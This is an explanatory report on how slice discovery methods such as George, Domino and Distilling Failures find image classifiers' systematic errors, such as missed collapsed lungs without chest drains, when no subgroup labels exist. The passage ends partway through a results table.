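# Finding a classifier's systematic errors without subgroup labels: George, Domino and Distilling Failures

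## What are systematic prediction errors, and why do overall scores hide them?

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each input, such as a photograph or an X-ray, to one of a fixed set of categories. Some classifiers are right about nearly all their inputs but repeatedly fail on one particular kind. These failures are called systematic errors. In a well-known example from chest radiology, a model for detecting collapsed lungs did well overall, but it relied partly on the presence of a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. It did much worse on patients without a drain.

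*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) found this in a model trained on CXR-14, a public dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist looked through the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then marked the collapsed-lung images in the test set as "drain" or "no drain" so the team could score the two groups separately. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a random image with the condition a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.0. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

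A patient with a drain has already been diagnosed and treated, and is at almost no further risk from the collapsed lung. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, so a detector is most useful for patients without a drain, whose condition nobody has spotted yet. But 80% of the collapsed lung cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly measured how well the model did on people who no longer needed it.

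Newer models have the same weakness. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) tested eight foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. They measured each model's sensitivity to small collapsed lungs, meaning the share of real cases it detected. With a simple classifier added on top of the unchanged model, two of the eight detected over 95% of the cases with a chest tube, but none did better than guessing on cases without one. Retraining all of one model, MedImageInsight, raised its sensitivity on the tube-free cases to only 0.72.

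### Basic terms

An input's class label is the category the classifier must predict for it, here "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung". Developers train the classifier on one set of labelled examples and hold back another, the validation set, to test it on new inputs.

A slice is a group of examples that share a characteristic. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* gives photos of vintage cars as an example. An error slice is a slice on which the model does clearly worse than elsewhere. A subgroup label, such as "no drain", records which slice an example belongs to. Many datasets don't have subgroup labels because ordinary training needs only class labels.

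An embedding represents an input as a list of numbers, with similar inputs getting similar lists. Treating these numbers as coordinates places similar inputs close together, so an algorithm can look for regions where the classifier's mistakes are concentrated.

### Scattered and systematic errors

A systematic error is predictable from some characteristic of the input. Every imperfect classifier makes some mistakes that follow no pattern, such as misclassifying an occasional blurred photo or odd camera angle, and knowing about one of these mistakes does not help predict the next.

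Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used CIFAR-100 to check that the difference is real. The dataset has 60,000 small photos in 20 broad classes, each made up of five narrower ones. They trained a model on the broad classes only and scored it on each narrow class. The worst narrow class could score more than 30 percentage points below its broad class. They then shuffled the narrow labels at random within each broad class and scored the model again. The variance between groups fell by 66% on average, so most of the unevenness was related to what the images showed. Some remained because any division of a dataset produces groups that differ a little by chance, so a slightly low score isn't enough to make a group an error slice.

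An average score can hide a serious systematic error. Suppose a validation set has 900 images of a common kind and 100 of a rare kind.

| Kind of image | Images | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900 | 98% | 18 |
| Rare | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 94.2% | 58 |

The rare tenth of the data produces 40 of the 58 errors, yet the overall figure looks respectable. Overall accuracy is the accuracy on each kind weighted by that kind's share of the data:

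$$0.9 \times 98\% + 0.1 \times 60\% = 94.2\%$$

A ten-point drop in accuracy on the rare images therefore lowers overall accuracy by only one point. If the rare kind made up 1% of the data instead of 10%, the same 60% accuracy would leave the overall figure at 97.6%. At the original 10% share, another model could have the same overall score as the first by scoring 94.2% on both kinds, with about 52 errors among the common images and 6 among the rare ones. Collecting more validation data with the same mix would make the overall score more precise, but it still wouldn't show how accuracy differs between the two kinds.

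### Why the subgroup labels are missing

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain distinct subsets that nobody has identified, and the model may do badly on some of them. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon explain in *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification* that the term comes from genetics, where it describes unrecognised variation within a population.

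With good subgroup labels, a developer could simply compute the score for each slice. But CXR-14 came without drain annotations, and *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes training a separate drain detector to supply them. Labels made this way contain mistakes. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) used automatic drain labels for the CXR-14 images without a collapsed lung. When they inspected five images, three of the five were labeled "no drain" although a drain was visible. They found only a small gap for the model MedCLIP, with an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, and these label errors make the gap hard to interpret.

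The patient characteristics that hospitals do record can mislead developers about the cause of a model's errors. Earlier studies found that models detect collapsed lungs unequally well in men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that the difference was no longer statistically significant once the data were balanced for chest drains, which suggests that drains caused much of it. A developer who compared only men and women would have found a real difference but probably misjudged its cause.

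Labelling every subgroup in advance is impractical. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon point to a skin-lesion dataset with over 2,000 diagnostic categories that still left out important visual differences. But detailed labelling of the findings that matter does seem to help. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercial model whose training labels covered 124 findings, including drains. Its AUC for ordinary collapsed lungs was 0.981, and it did not do meaningfully worse on patients without a drain. The evidence is limited because the test set had only 65 such cases without a drain, it came from the same population as the training data, and Seah's contact address is at the company that sells the model. Still, the result suggests that developers can avoid the drain problem when they know what to label.

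### Three causes

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) surveys published cases of error slices and sorts them by cause: rare subgroups, misleading correlations and mislabelled subgroups.

**Rare subgroups.** Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts a model to reduce its average loss, a numerical measure of how wrong its predictions are. A rare subgroup has few examples, so it contributes little to average loss or overall accuracy. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues removed 75% of the mountain photos from the CIFAR-100 training data, accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 71%, while accuracy on the broad class that contains them fell only from 87% to 82%.

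Classifiers do not always fail on rare subgroups. In MURA, a dataset of bone and joint X-rays, metal implants made up 11% of the abnormal cases, yet the AUC for them was 0.98, compared with 0.91 for all abnormal cases. Metal is easy to see on an X-ray, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues count subtle visual features as another cause of failure. In *No Subclass Left Behind* (2022, revised from a 2020 paper), Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues call subgroups that closely resemble another class inherently hard, because there is a limit to how well any model can do on them, even with perfect subgroup labels.

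**Misleading correlations.** If a feature usually appears together with a class, a model can use the feature as a substitute for the class. Chest drains are one example. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues deliberately created another in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*. They selected 30,000 celebrity photos in which wearing a necktie and wearing eyeglasses had a correlation of 0.8, and trained a model to detect neckties. The model correctly found no tie on 99.1% of the people without one, but the reported figure for those of them who wore eyeglasses was 51.9%.

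A correlation of this kind tends to produce both false positives and false negatives. The model predicts a tie when a person wears glasses but no tie, and it can miss a tie when the person wears no glasses. Similarly, a model for chest X-rays can flag normal lungs that have a drain and miss collapsed lungs that don't.

**Mislabelled subgroups.** Label errors can be concentrated in one slice, and a model trained on them learns the errors. In MURA, whose labels came from radiologists' routine work, only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease were labelled abnormal. The model's AUC on that disease was 0.76, though label errors may not be the only reason, because the signs of the disease are also subtle. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues isolated the effect of label errors in a controlled test on CIFAR-100. When they gave a quarter of the mountain photos a wrong broad label in training, accuracy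 on mountains fell from 90% to 73%. Label errors in a validation set are a separate problem, because some of the model's apparent mistakes may be correct answers.

### Why people cannot simply read through the errors

Reading through the errors worked for chest drains, where the effect was large and the reader was a radiologist who knew what a drain implied. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon caution that this kind of audit finds only fairly large effects, those visible in the number of images a person can look through.

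The tutorial by Eyuboglu and colleagues tested how well a widely used image classifier could pick out cars among 50,000 photos. The AUC was 99.77%, and at the usual decision threshold the classifier made 155 errors, several of which appeared to be cars that the dataset had mislabelled as something else. The team found it hard and slow to spot trends by scrolling through the images. At the same error rate, a million photos would give 3,100 errors to look through. Looking at the errors alone is also not enough, because if 30 of the 155 images showed red cars, that would mean little unless red cars were less common among the images the model got right.

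Another common tool is the heat map. Programs such as Grad-CAM colour the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction, and a person then has to work out what the coloured areas have in common across many images. The model fails on X-rays without a drain, where there is no drain to colour. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) tested a similar situation with simple synthetic images. Heat maps of images without the misleading feature gave no obvious sign that the model depended on it, even though a trained classifier could detect the dependence from the heat maps.

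Both approaches also invite confirmation bias, as Eyuboglu and colleagues note in *Domino*. Someone who already suspects that drains explain the errors will look for drains, and will find some in a large set of X-rays.

### The discovery problem

A slice discovery method is an algorithm that searches for error slices automatically. This report covers George (2020), Domino (2022) and Distilling Failures (2022) in the non-temporal setting, where each input is treated as a single item with one embedding, not as a sequence with separate parts.

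Eyuboglu and colleagues give a formal definition of what such a method should find. Let $X$ be an input, $Y$ its class label and $h(X)$ the classifier's prediction. Let $S$ be 1 if the example belongs to a given slice and 0 if it does not. Let $\ell$ be a score for a single prediction; for accuracy, $\ell$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The slice is an error slice if

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y) \mid S=1] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y) \mid S=0] - \epsilon$$

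where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. In words, average performance inside the slice is lower than average performance outside it by more than a margin $\epsilon$. The right margin depends on the application, and in their own experiments Eyuboglu and colleagues used ten percentage points of accuracy. The rare images in the worked example qualify easily, since 60% is less than 98% minus 10 points.

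This inequality alone is too easy to satisfy. The set of all misclassified images has zero accuracy, so it satisfies the inequality for any reasonable margin, but a developer learns nothing new from it. The definition therefore also requires a slice to be coherent, meaning that its members share a concept that an expert in the field would recognise.

The method receives a trained classifier and a set of examples with class labels, but no subgroup labels. It returns a number of slicing functions, each of which takes an example and its class label and answers 1 (in the slice) or 0 (not in it). The search succeeds if, for every true error slice, at least one function picks out examples that mostly belong to it:

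$$P(S=1 \mid \psi(X,Y)=1) > \beta$$

Here $\psi$ is the slicing function and $\beta$ is a chosen threshold. The criterion measures only precision, so a function that selects ten drain-free X-rays and nothing else would pass, even if it missed hundreds more. Checking the criterion also requires the true value of $S$ for each selected example, which is the subgroup label that a developer with a new model does not have.

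## How can errors be grouped when no subgroup has been labelled?

Without subgroup labels, a slice discovery method has to group inputs by similarity. If a classifier errs unusually often on inputs with similar embeddings, whatever those inputs share may help explain the errors.

### The shared steps

George, Domino and Distilling Failures all follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Embed every example, using either the classifier's own internal features or a separate pretrained network.
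2. Run the classifier and compare each prediction with the class label.
3. Look for regions of the embedding, or directions through it, where errors gather.
4. Inspect the most typical examples of each group, or match them with a short description, to work out what they share.

The methods differ most in step 3. George (Sohoni and colleagues, *No Subclass Left Behind*) splits each class into clusters and measures accuracy in each one. Domino fits a statistical model to the embeddings, class labels and predictions together. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) trains a linear classifier for each class to separate right predictions from wrong ones. This gives a direction along which images get harder.

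Finding error slices requires both the embeddings and the predictions. *AIA$^{2}$* (2026) explains that clustering by embedding alone groups similar inputs whether or not the model fails on them, while clustering by prediction alone groups unrelated inputs that happen to get the same output. *AIA$^{2}$* therefore multiplies each example's prediction probabilities by a weight, which controls their influence, and appends them to its embedding. Without some such control, the predictions can have too little influence. When Eyuboglu and colleagues appended each example's loss to its embedding as one extra number, standard clustering often missed the error slices, probably because the rest of the embedding outweighed the loss.

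*HiBug2* (2025) calls methods that form groups before naming them "slice-then-tag". Other methods start from a list of named attributes and compare accuracy across combinations of them. Their groups are easy to describe, but they can only find errors that match something on the list. A slice-then-tag method can find patterns no one anticipated, but it may return a group that can't be named.

### What the steps need

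The procedure doesn't need subgroup labels, but it does need correct class labels. Sohoni and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by mislabelling the class of a fixed share of each subgroup. With a small change to discard tiny clusters, George still beat standard training on the worst subgroup, by 3 points of accuracy on handwritten digits and 4 points of AUC on skin lesions. This worked only while a class had fewer mislabelled examples than its smallest subgroup had members. Beyond that point, a group of mislabelled examples becomes hard to tell from a real subgroup.

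The classifier must also make enough errors to reveal a pattern. Jain and colleagues faced this problem with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photos in ten classes. A standard network classified 93% of the photos correctly, which would leave only about 70 errors per class in a validation set of 10,000. They did most of their analysis on a weaker model, trained on a fifth of the data, which was right 79% of the time and made about 210 errors per class. At 99% accuracy, there would be only about 10 errors per class, so developers need more labelled data to find the remaining weaknesses of more accurate classifiers.

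Those errors should come from data the classifier did not train on. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* that deep networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so the few remaining mistakes reveal little about how the model will do on new inputs. Domino and Distilling Failures search a validation set for this reason. George clusters the training data as well, because it later retrains the model on those clusters.

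The embedding also has to reflect the characteristic that defines the subgroup. Sohoni and colleagues compared two small networks trained on the same data to sort handwritten digits into "below five" and "five or above". The individual digits formed clear clusters in the features of the convolutional network, which processes an image in small overlapping patches. The clusters were much less distinct in the features of the fully connected network.

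### Why an accuracy gap implies some separation

For the classifier's own features, Sohoni and colleagues give an argument that an error slice must stand out at least a little.

A neural network turns an input $X$ into a list of features $f(X)$, and its final layer computes the prediction from those features alone. Take two subgroups, A and B, of the same class, so that the correct answer is the same for both. The final layer gives that answer in some region $R$ of the feature space and a different answer everywhere else. A subgroup's accuracy is therefore the share of its examples whose features fall in $R$:

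$$\text{accuracy}(A) = P(f(X) \in R \mid A)$$

If A and B had identical feature distributions, the same share of each would fall in $R$ and their accuracies would be equal. So if the accuracies differ, the feature distributions must differ, and a larger accuracy gap implies more separation between the distributions.

Suppose A and B have 100 images each, and the model is 90% accurate on A and 60% accurate on B. Sorting the images by whether the model got them right gives two piles:

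| | From A | From B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Wrong | 10 | 40 | 50 |

A makes up 60% of the first pile and B makes up 80% of the second, whereas random piles would be about half and half. For equal-sized subgroups with accuracies $a$ and $b$, where $a > b$, the general shares are

$$\frac{a}{a+b} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1-b}{2-a-b}$$

If the model were always right on A and always wrong on B, separating its correct predictions from its errors would separate the two subgroups exactly.

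This guarantees only that the features separate right predictions from wrong ones, which the developer can already tell apart by checking the class labels. B can be recovered as a recognisable group only if the features also distinguish its images in some other way, which does not follow from the argument.

The set of misclassified images is even less informative when the failing subgroup is rare. In the earlier example with 900 common images and 100 rare ones, the rare images produced 40 of the 58 errors. If accuracy on the common images were 95% instead of 98%, the common images would produce 45 of the 85 errors, more than half.

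George's results on Waterbirds, a set of bird photos, show how large the shortfall can be. The task is to tell water-birds from land-birds, and 95% of the birds appear against a matching background. Water-birds on land make up 5% of their class. George found a cluster containing about 91% of them, but they made up only about 19% of that cluster. That is nearly four times their share of the class, yet someone looking through the cluster would mostly see water-birds on water. For this dataset, George clustered on a single number, an example's position relative to the boundary between the two classes. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially picks out the examples that the network got wrong or nearly wrong.

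The argument also requires subgroups to differ in accuracy on the data being used, so it doesn't apply to a training set that the classifier fits perfectly, where accuracy is 100% on every subgroup. And it covers only the features from which the classifier computes its prediction. Two subgroups could look the same in an outside embedding such as CLIP and still have different accuracies if the classifier uses a detail that CLIP doesn't encode.

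### Why more than one grouping can fit

Even a good embedding does not determine a single correct set of groups. In a skin-lesion dataset called ISIC, about half of the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch, which makes them very easy to classify. George almost always separated images with a patch from those without one. In 70% of training runs, which differed only in their random starting points, it also split the images without a patch into those that had needed a biopsy to diagnose and those that had not.

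Both groupings describe a real weakness. With standard training, the model's AUC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 when the benign images included only those without a patch, and 0.875 when they included only those that had needed a biopsy. A developer who got only the coarser grouping, based on patches, would miss that the biopsied benign images were the hardest cases.

The number of groups is also partly a choice. Sohoni and colleagues varied it on the digits task and then retrained the model to do better on its worst cluster. Accuracy on the worst true subgroup was 95.0% with 2 clusters per class, 96.3% with 5, 95.9% with 10, 94.4% with 25 and 90.8% with 100. Too few clusters can merge different subgroups, and too many break them into meaningless fragments.

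*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) notes that one example may belong to several slices at once. An X-ray could belong to one slice because of the camera's position and to another because of the patient's age. Domino's statistical model assumes that each example comes from a single slice, so it cannot represent an X-ray that belongs to both. Distilling Failures finds one direction per class, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this captures only the most prominent failure when a class has several.

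Researchers have tried two ways of narrowing the choice. Yu and colleagues look for a slice that combines high loss with what they call manifold compactness. To measure compactness, they link each example to its nearest neighbours in an embedding and count the links within the slice relative to its size. They take high compactness as a sign of coherence. This makes the preference for coherent groups explicit, but the links still depend on the embedding.

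Alternatively, a person can help group the errors. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), an algorithm selects errors that probably belong together, and an annotator checks whether they share a pattern. In a test with toxic comments, this achieved competitive accuracy on several slices with 2% to 10% of the available slice labels. The method requires some subgroup labelling, but it provides evidence about which groupings people recognise.

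### Tests of different embeddings

A developer can take the embedding from the classifier itself, usually from the layer just before the output. The main alternatives are general-purpose pretrained networks, such as BiT and CLIP. BiT was trained on a very large collection of images. CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, and is cross-modal, meaning that it places images and phrases in the same space.

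Eyuboglu and colleagues compared these options by running the same Domino grouping algorithm on each embedding. They measured precision-at-10, the share of the ten highest-ranked examples in a discovered slice that belong to the known slice. For trained photo classifiers, CLIP and BiT did equally well, and both beat the classifier's own features by nearly 15 percentage points.

The gap was much smaller on slices caused by a misleading correlation. A classifier that relies on eyeglasses to detect neckties has to represent eyeglasses somewhere in its features, so those features can help reveal the error. A classifier that fails on a rare subgroup may never have learned to represent what distinguishes it. On chest X-rays, the classifier's own features also did worst on slices caused by rarity or label errors but were competitive on correlation slices.

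The team also ran tests with simulated classifiers, whose predictions they generated at random with a higher error rate inside the known slice than outside it. This made it unlikely that any other coherent error slice existed. The mean precision-at-10 was:

| Data | Best cross-modal embedding | Best embedding without text |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.570 (CLIP) | about 0.48 (BiT) |
| Chest X-rays | 0.765 (ConVIRT) | 0.695 (BiT) |
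| Brain-wave recordings | 0.697 (EEG-CLIP) | 0.532 (a seizure classifier's features) |

Embeddings trained with text performed better on all three types of data, but CLIP's lead over BiT on photographs disappeared with real classifiers. The brain-wave result comes from only 30 test cases, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly.

The medical results also depended on extra data. Eyuboglu and colleagues expected CLIP to represent X-rays poorly, so they trained new embeddings on medical images and recordings paired with doctors' reports. They trained the X-ray embeddings on data from 70% of the patients in the hospital dataset that also supplied the test cases, but used none of the test images. A developer without thousands of suitable reports might not get results as good.

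Sohoni and colleagues found that the best embedding changed from one dataset to another. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photos, the task was to identify blond hair, and only 6% of the blond people were men. They clustered the images, then used group DRO, which trains a model to minimise the loss of its worst group instead of the average loss. The table gives accuracy on the subgroup where each model did worst:

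| Training | Worst-group accuracy on CelebA |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 40.3% |
| George with the classifier's own features | 53.7% |
| George with BiT features | 87.3% |
| Group DRO with the true subgroup labels | 89.3% |

The clusters explain most of this improvement. With the classifier's own features, blond men made up about 14% of the cluster that matched them best. With BiT features, they made up about 93%, although that cluster contained 68% of all the blond men, down from 88%. BiT brought George close to the result with true labels, but overall accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.5%.

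On the birds, digits and skin lesions, however, George did better with the classifier's own features than with BiT's. The digits task had very few 8s in its training data, and BiT never placed them in a separate cluster. Sohoni and colleagues conclude that task-specific information mattered on these datasets. A general image network that separates men from women well in photographs will not necessarily separate handwritten digits well.

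Jain and colleagues also tested the choice of features on CelebA, using a classifier that labelled faces as old or young. Its training set had four times as many old men as old women, and four times as many young women as young men. The classifier was about 90% accurate on the common combinations and 54% to 57% accurate on the rare ones. They then ranked test images from hardest to easiest and checked how many of the hardest belonged to the rare combinations. On this measure, features from Inception, an image network trained without text, were only slightly worse than CLIP's.

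The classifier's own features produced a ranking much like the one from its confidence scores, so they added little. The classifier had also fit the training images perfectly, and the linear classifier trained on its features predicted that it had classified all of them correctly, including those of old women. A developer could not have used those predictions to find training examples that needed more weight.

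This result seems to conflict with Domino's. Gender and age were correlated in the training data, and Eyuboglu and colleagues found the classifier's own features competitive on correlation slices. Overfitting may partly explain the difference. Eyuboglu and colleagues stopped training early, based on validation performance, while Jain and colleagues used a classifier that fit its training set perfectly. The tests also used different grouping algorithms and measures, so they do not settle how well a classifier's own features reveal a misleading correlation.

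### Own features or outside features

The advantage of using the classifier's own features is that they determine its predictions. The separability argument applies to them, and they are likely to contain any misleading feature the classifier depends on. But they can fit the training data too closely. Jain and colleagues explain that a network may memorise the few older women in its training set, giving them features quite unlike those of older women it has not seen. Older women would then not form one group that a simple method could find.

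Outside features avoid that problem because they don't depend on the classifier's training data. They also require access only to the classifier's predictions, so a developer can examine a model owned by another company. A cross-modal embedding can also match a group of images with a phrase.

But an outside network may group images by characteristics that have little to do with the classifier's errors. *HiBug2* describes CLIP's embedding as entangled, meaning that it mixes different attributes together, which makes it hard to cluster images by the ones relevant to a particular task. Eyuboglu and colleagues note that CLIP may also reflect social biases in its web training data, and they ask whether this makes errors on some underrepresented groups harder to find.

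Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object to relying on an outside model to explain errors, because its description may fit the images well without identifying what went wrong inside the classifier. CB-SLICE works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict recognisable concepts such as "asymmetry" and then predict the class from them. It groups errors by the model's concept scores, so each group comes with the concepts most responsible for it. In their tests, it recovered known biases better than earlier methods. It cannot be applied directly to an ordinary classifier, and it needs examples labelled with concepts as well as classes.

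*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) groups examples using the classifier itself and doesn't require named concepts. It uses influence functions to estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction, then groups examples whose predictions were influenced by similar training examples. Two photos can therefore be grouped together because the classifier relied on the same training examples for both, even if an outside network would place them far apart.

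Choosing among embeddings automatically is difficult. George uses the Silhouette score, which is high when examples lie close to their own cluster and far from the others. BiT's clusters scored much lower than those from the classifier's own features on every dataset, even CelebA, where BiT worked far better, so a high score did not reliably indicate useful clusters. Sohoni and colleagues suggest comparing the clusters with a small validation set that has subgroup labels, if the developer can obtain one.

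## How does George find hidden subclasses?

George is based on the observation that a class label records only part of what an example shows. *Addressing Hidden Stratification* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a dataset of cats and dogs labeled by species but not breed. Some cat breeds look more like dogs than others do, and some breeds have few photos. A subclass is a subgroup within a class, such as a breed. George looks for subclasses by training a network on the class labels, then clustering the examples in each class by their features in the network.

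### The data model

Sohoni and colleagues justify the clustering with a statistical model of how labelled data arise:

1. Each example has a list of hidden attributes, $Z = (Z_1, \dots, Z_k)$, and each attribute is either +1 or −1. Every combination of values is a different subclass.
2. The attributes produce a list of numerical features, $V$. These follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) for given attributes, so the examples of one subclass form a cloud around a centre.
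3. A fixed function turns the features into the input, $X = g(V)$, for example the pixels of a photo.
4. Another fixed function gives the class label, $Y = h(Z)$, which may depend on only some of the attributes.

The developer sees only $X$ and $Y$. In the Waterbirds photos, two attributes are the kind of bird and the background. The class label records only the kind of bird, so each class contains two subclasses.

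The Gaussian assumption rules out arbitrary groups, such as the set of all misclassified images. It also makes clustering a natural way to search, because each subclass has its own cloud in $V$. But $V$ is hidden, so George uses the features of a trained network instead. These are a good substitute only if the network roughly reverses $g$, recovering the underlying features from the pixels.

Sohoni and colleagues prove that, under this model, retraining on estimated subclasses can approach the best possible worst-group loss at about the same rate, as the amount of data grows, as retraining on the true subclasses. The proof requires Gaussian subclasses and access to $V$, and they acknowledge that its conditions on the estimates are hard to meet in practice. The theorem is therefore better read as a reason to try clustering than as a guarantee that it will work on real images.

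### Two causes of poor performance

In this model, a classifier might do badly on a subclass for two reasons. The first is inherent hardness, which Sohoni and colleagues define as the lowest worst-group error that any classifier of a given type can reach. Only a more flexible type of classifier or more informative inputs can lower it.

The second cause is imbalance. Example 3.1 in the paper shows how it can make standard training fail on a subclass that is not hard. The example has two classes, each with a common and a rare subclass, and every data point has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The rare subclass makes up a share $\alpha$ of its class.

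| Class | Subclass | Share of class | Centre $(x_1, x_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Common | $1-\alpha$ | (4, 4) |
| Positive | Rare | $\alpha$ | (−4, 2) |
| Negative | Common | $1-\alpha$ | (−4, −4) |
| Negative | Rare | $\alpha$ | (4, −2) |

Each cloud has a standard deviation of $\alpha$, so the clouds tighten as the rare subclasses shrink. A linear classifier predicts "positive" when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is above zero. The two classes mirror each other, so it is enough to follow the positive one. Its average loss is approximately

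$$(1-\alpha)\,L(4w_1+4w_2) + \alpha\,L(-4w_1+2w_2)$$

where $L(m) = \log(1+e^{-m})$ is the logistic loss, which falls as the score $m$ rises. When $\alpha$ is tiny, the first term decides almost everything. With a limit on the overall size of the weights, the classifier makes $4w_1+4w_2$ as large as possible by setting the two weights equal, which puts the boundary at $x_1+x_2=0$.

The rare positive subclass is centred at (−4, 2), where $x_1+x_2=-2$, so it lies on the wrong side of the decision boundary. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, accuracy on this subclass falls towards zero at least in proportion to $\alpha$, but overall accuracy approaches 100% because the failing examples are a vanishing part of the data.

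Group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group, has to keep both scores high. It does best when they are equal:

$$4w_1+4w_2 = -4w_1+2w_2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_2=-4w_1$$

The boundary is then the line $x_2 = x_1/4$, which has all four centres on the correct side, each about 2.9 units away. With standard training, the common centres are 5.7 units from the boundary on the correct side, and the rare ones are 1.4 units from it on the wrong side. A straight line can classify every group correctly, but standard training barely favours it.

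Subclass labels would solve the problem in this example, but they cannot make an inherently hard subclass easy to classify. In the skin-lesion data, even training with the true labels for coloured patches barely changed the AUC on benign images without a patch (0.923, against 0.922 with standard training). Sohoni and colleagues suspect that these images are inherently harder, or that the network is too limited to separate them.

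### From a trained network to clusters

George first trains a network on the class labels. Sohoni and colleagues tried both ordinary settings and heavy regularisation, a strong penalty on large weights, and kept whichever network gave better-separated clusters. For Waterbirds and CelebA, the celebrity photo dataset, that was the heavily regularised network.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports earlier experiments that help explain why. It introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto land or water backgrounds. With ordinary settings, a standard network classified every training image correctly, including those in the rare groups. With the strong penalty, it classified 97.6% of training images correctly overall, but only 35.7% in the worst group. The penalty stops the network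 from memorising its rare examples, so they stay on the wrong side of the decision boundary, where a clustering algorithm can pick them out.

George next takes the features from the penultimate layer, the one just before the output, and handles each class separately. Each image can have thousands of these features, so George compresses them in one of two ways. One is UMAP, an algorithm that shortens each list of numbers while keeping each example near its closest neighbours as far as possible. Sohoni and colleagues used it to reduce the features to two numbers per image for the handwritten digits and the skin lesions.

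The alternative keeps only the part of the features that is perpendicular to the decision boundary:

$$\frac{w \cdot f(X)}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here $f(X)$ is the list of features and $w$ is the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The result is a single number that reflects how far an example lies towards one class or the other. Sohoni and colleagues call this number the loss component, and they used it for Waterbirds and CelebA. Combining it with UMAP gave worse results than using one of them alone.

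George then has to choose the number of clusters. For each class it tries every number from 2 to 10 and keeps the one with the highest average Silhouette score, which for a single example is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is the example's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The clustering itself usually fits a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds, as in the data model. Because the search starts at two, George always splits a class, even one with no meaningful subclasses. The existence of a cluster is therefore no evidence of a problem until the developer has measured accuracy on it.

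Sohoni and colleagues saw in plots of the clusters that standard algorithms often missed small groups, even well-separated ones. These are often the rare subclasses on which the classifier fails. George therefore over-clusters, dividing each cluster into five pieces. A piece becomes a separate cluster only if it has more than a minimum number of examples and a better Silhouette score than the same examples had before the split. Otherwise its examples stay in the original cluster. This filter removes spurious fragments, whose accuracy can be very low by chance. Sohoni and colleagues skipped over-clustering when they used the loss component, because it tended to split this one-dimensional component into strange intervals. They therefore did not use it for the Waterbirds and CelebA results based on the classifier's own features.

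Finally, George assigns each validation example to one of the clusters it fitted on the training data, and the developer computes accuracy for each cluster. Clustering takes little time compared with training. It takes about 1 minute on Waterbirds, after 90 minutes of training, and 17 minutes on CelebA, after 177 minutes.

A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of Sohoni and colleagues' paper called the clustering step "somewhat intricate" and questioned how well George would work if its details changed. The reviewer also pointed out that every test had only two classes and one or two subclasses of interest. George can in principle handle more, but these experiments do not test that.

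### The indirect role of errors

George forms its clusters before checking which predictions are wrong, whereas Domino and Distilling Failures take the predictions into account from the start. George can therefore return clusters unrelated to errors. For example, it often divided the skin images with a patch by the patch's colour. It can also find a subclass that nobody suspected. In 60% of runs on the digits, it split the 7s into two styles, and one small cluster consisted largely of 7s with a line through the stem. The classifier's accuracy on that cluster was below 90%.

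The contrast is weaker for Waterbirds and CelebA, because the loss component largely reflects whether the network was right.

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) ran a simplified version of Domino on chest X-rays and skin lesions and varied the weight of the classifier's predictions in the grouping. More weight first produced larger accuracy gaps between groups, but beyond a certain point it also made the groups much less coherent. At the setting they chose for skin lesions, one group of 721 benign and 17 malignant images had an accuracy of 5%. George's groups may have less extreme accuracies because George does not look for errors as directly.

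### Recovery of known subclasses

To test the clusters, Sohoni and colleagues ran George on datasets with known subclasses without giving it the subclass labels. For each subclass, they picked the cluster that matched it best and computed precision, the share of the cluster that belongs to the subclass, and recall, the share of the subclass that ended up in the cluster.

| Subclass | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
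|---|---|---|---|
| Water-birds on land (Waterbirds) | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
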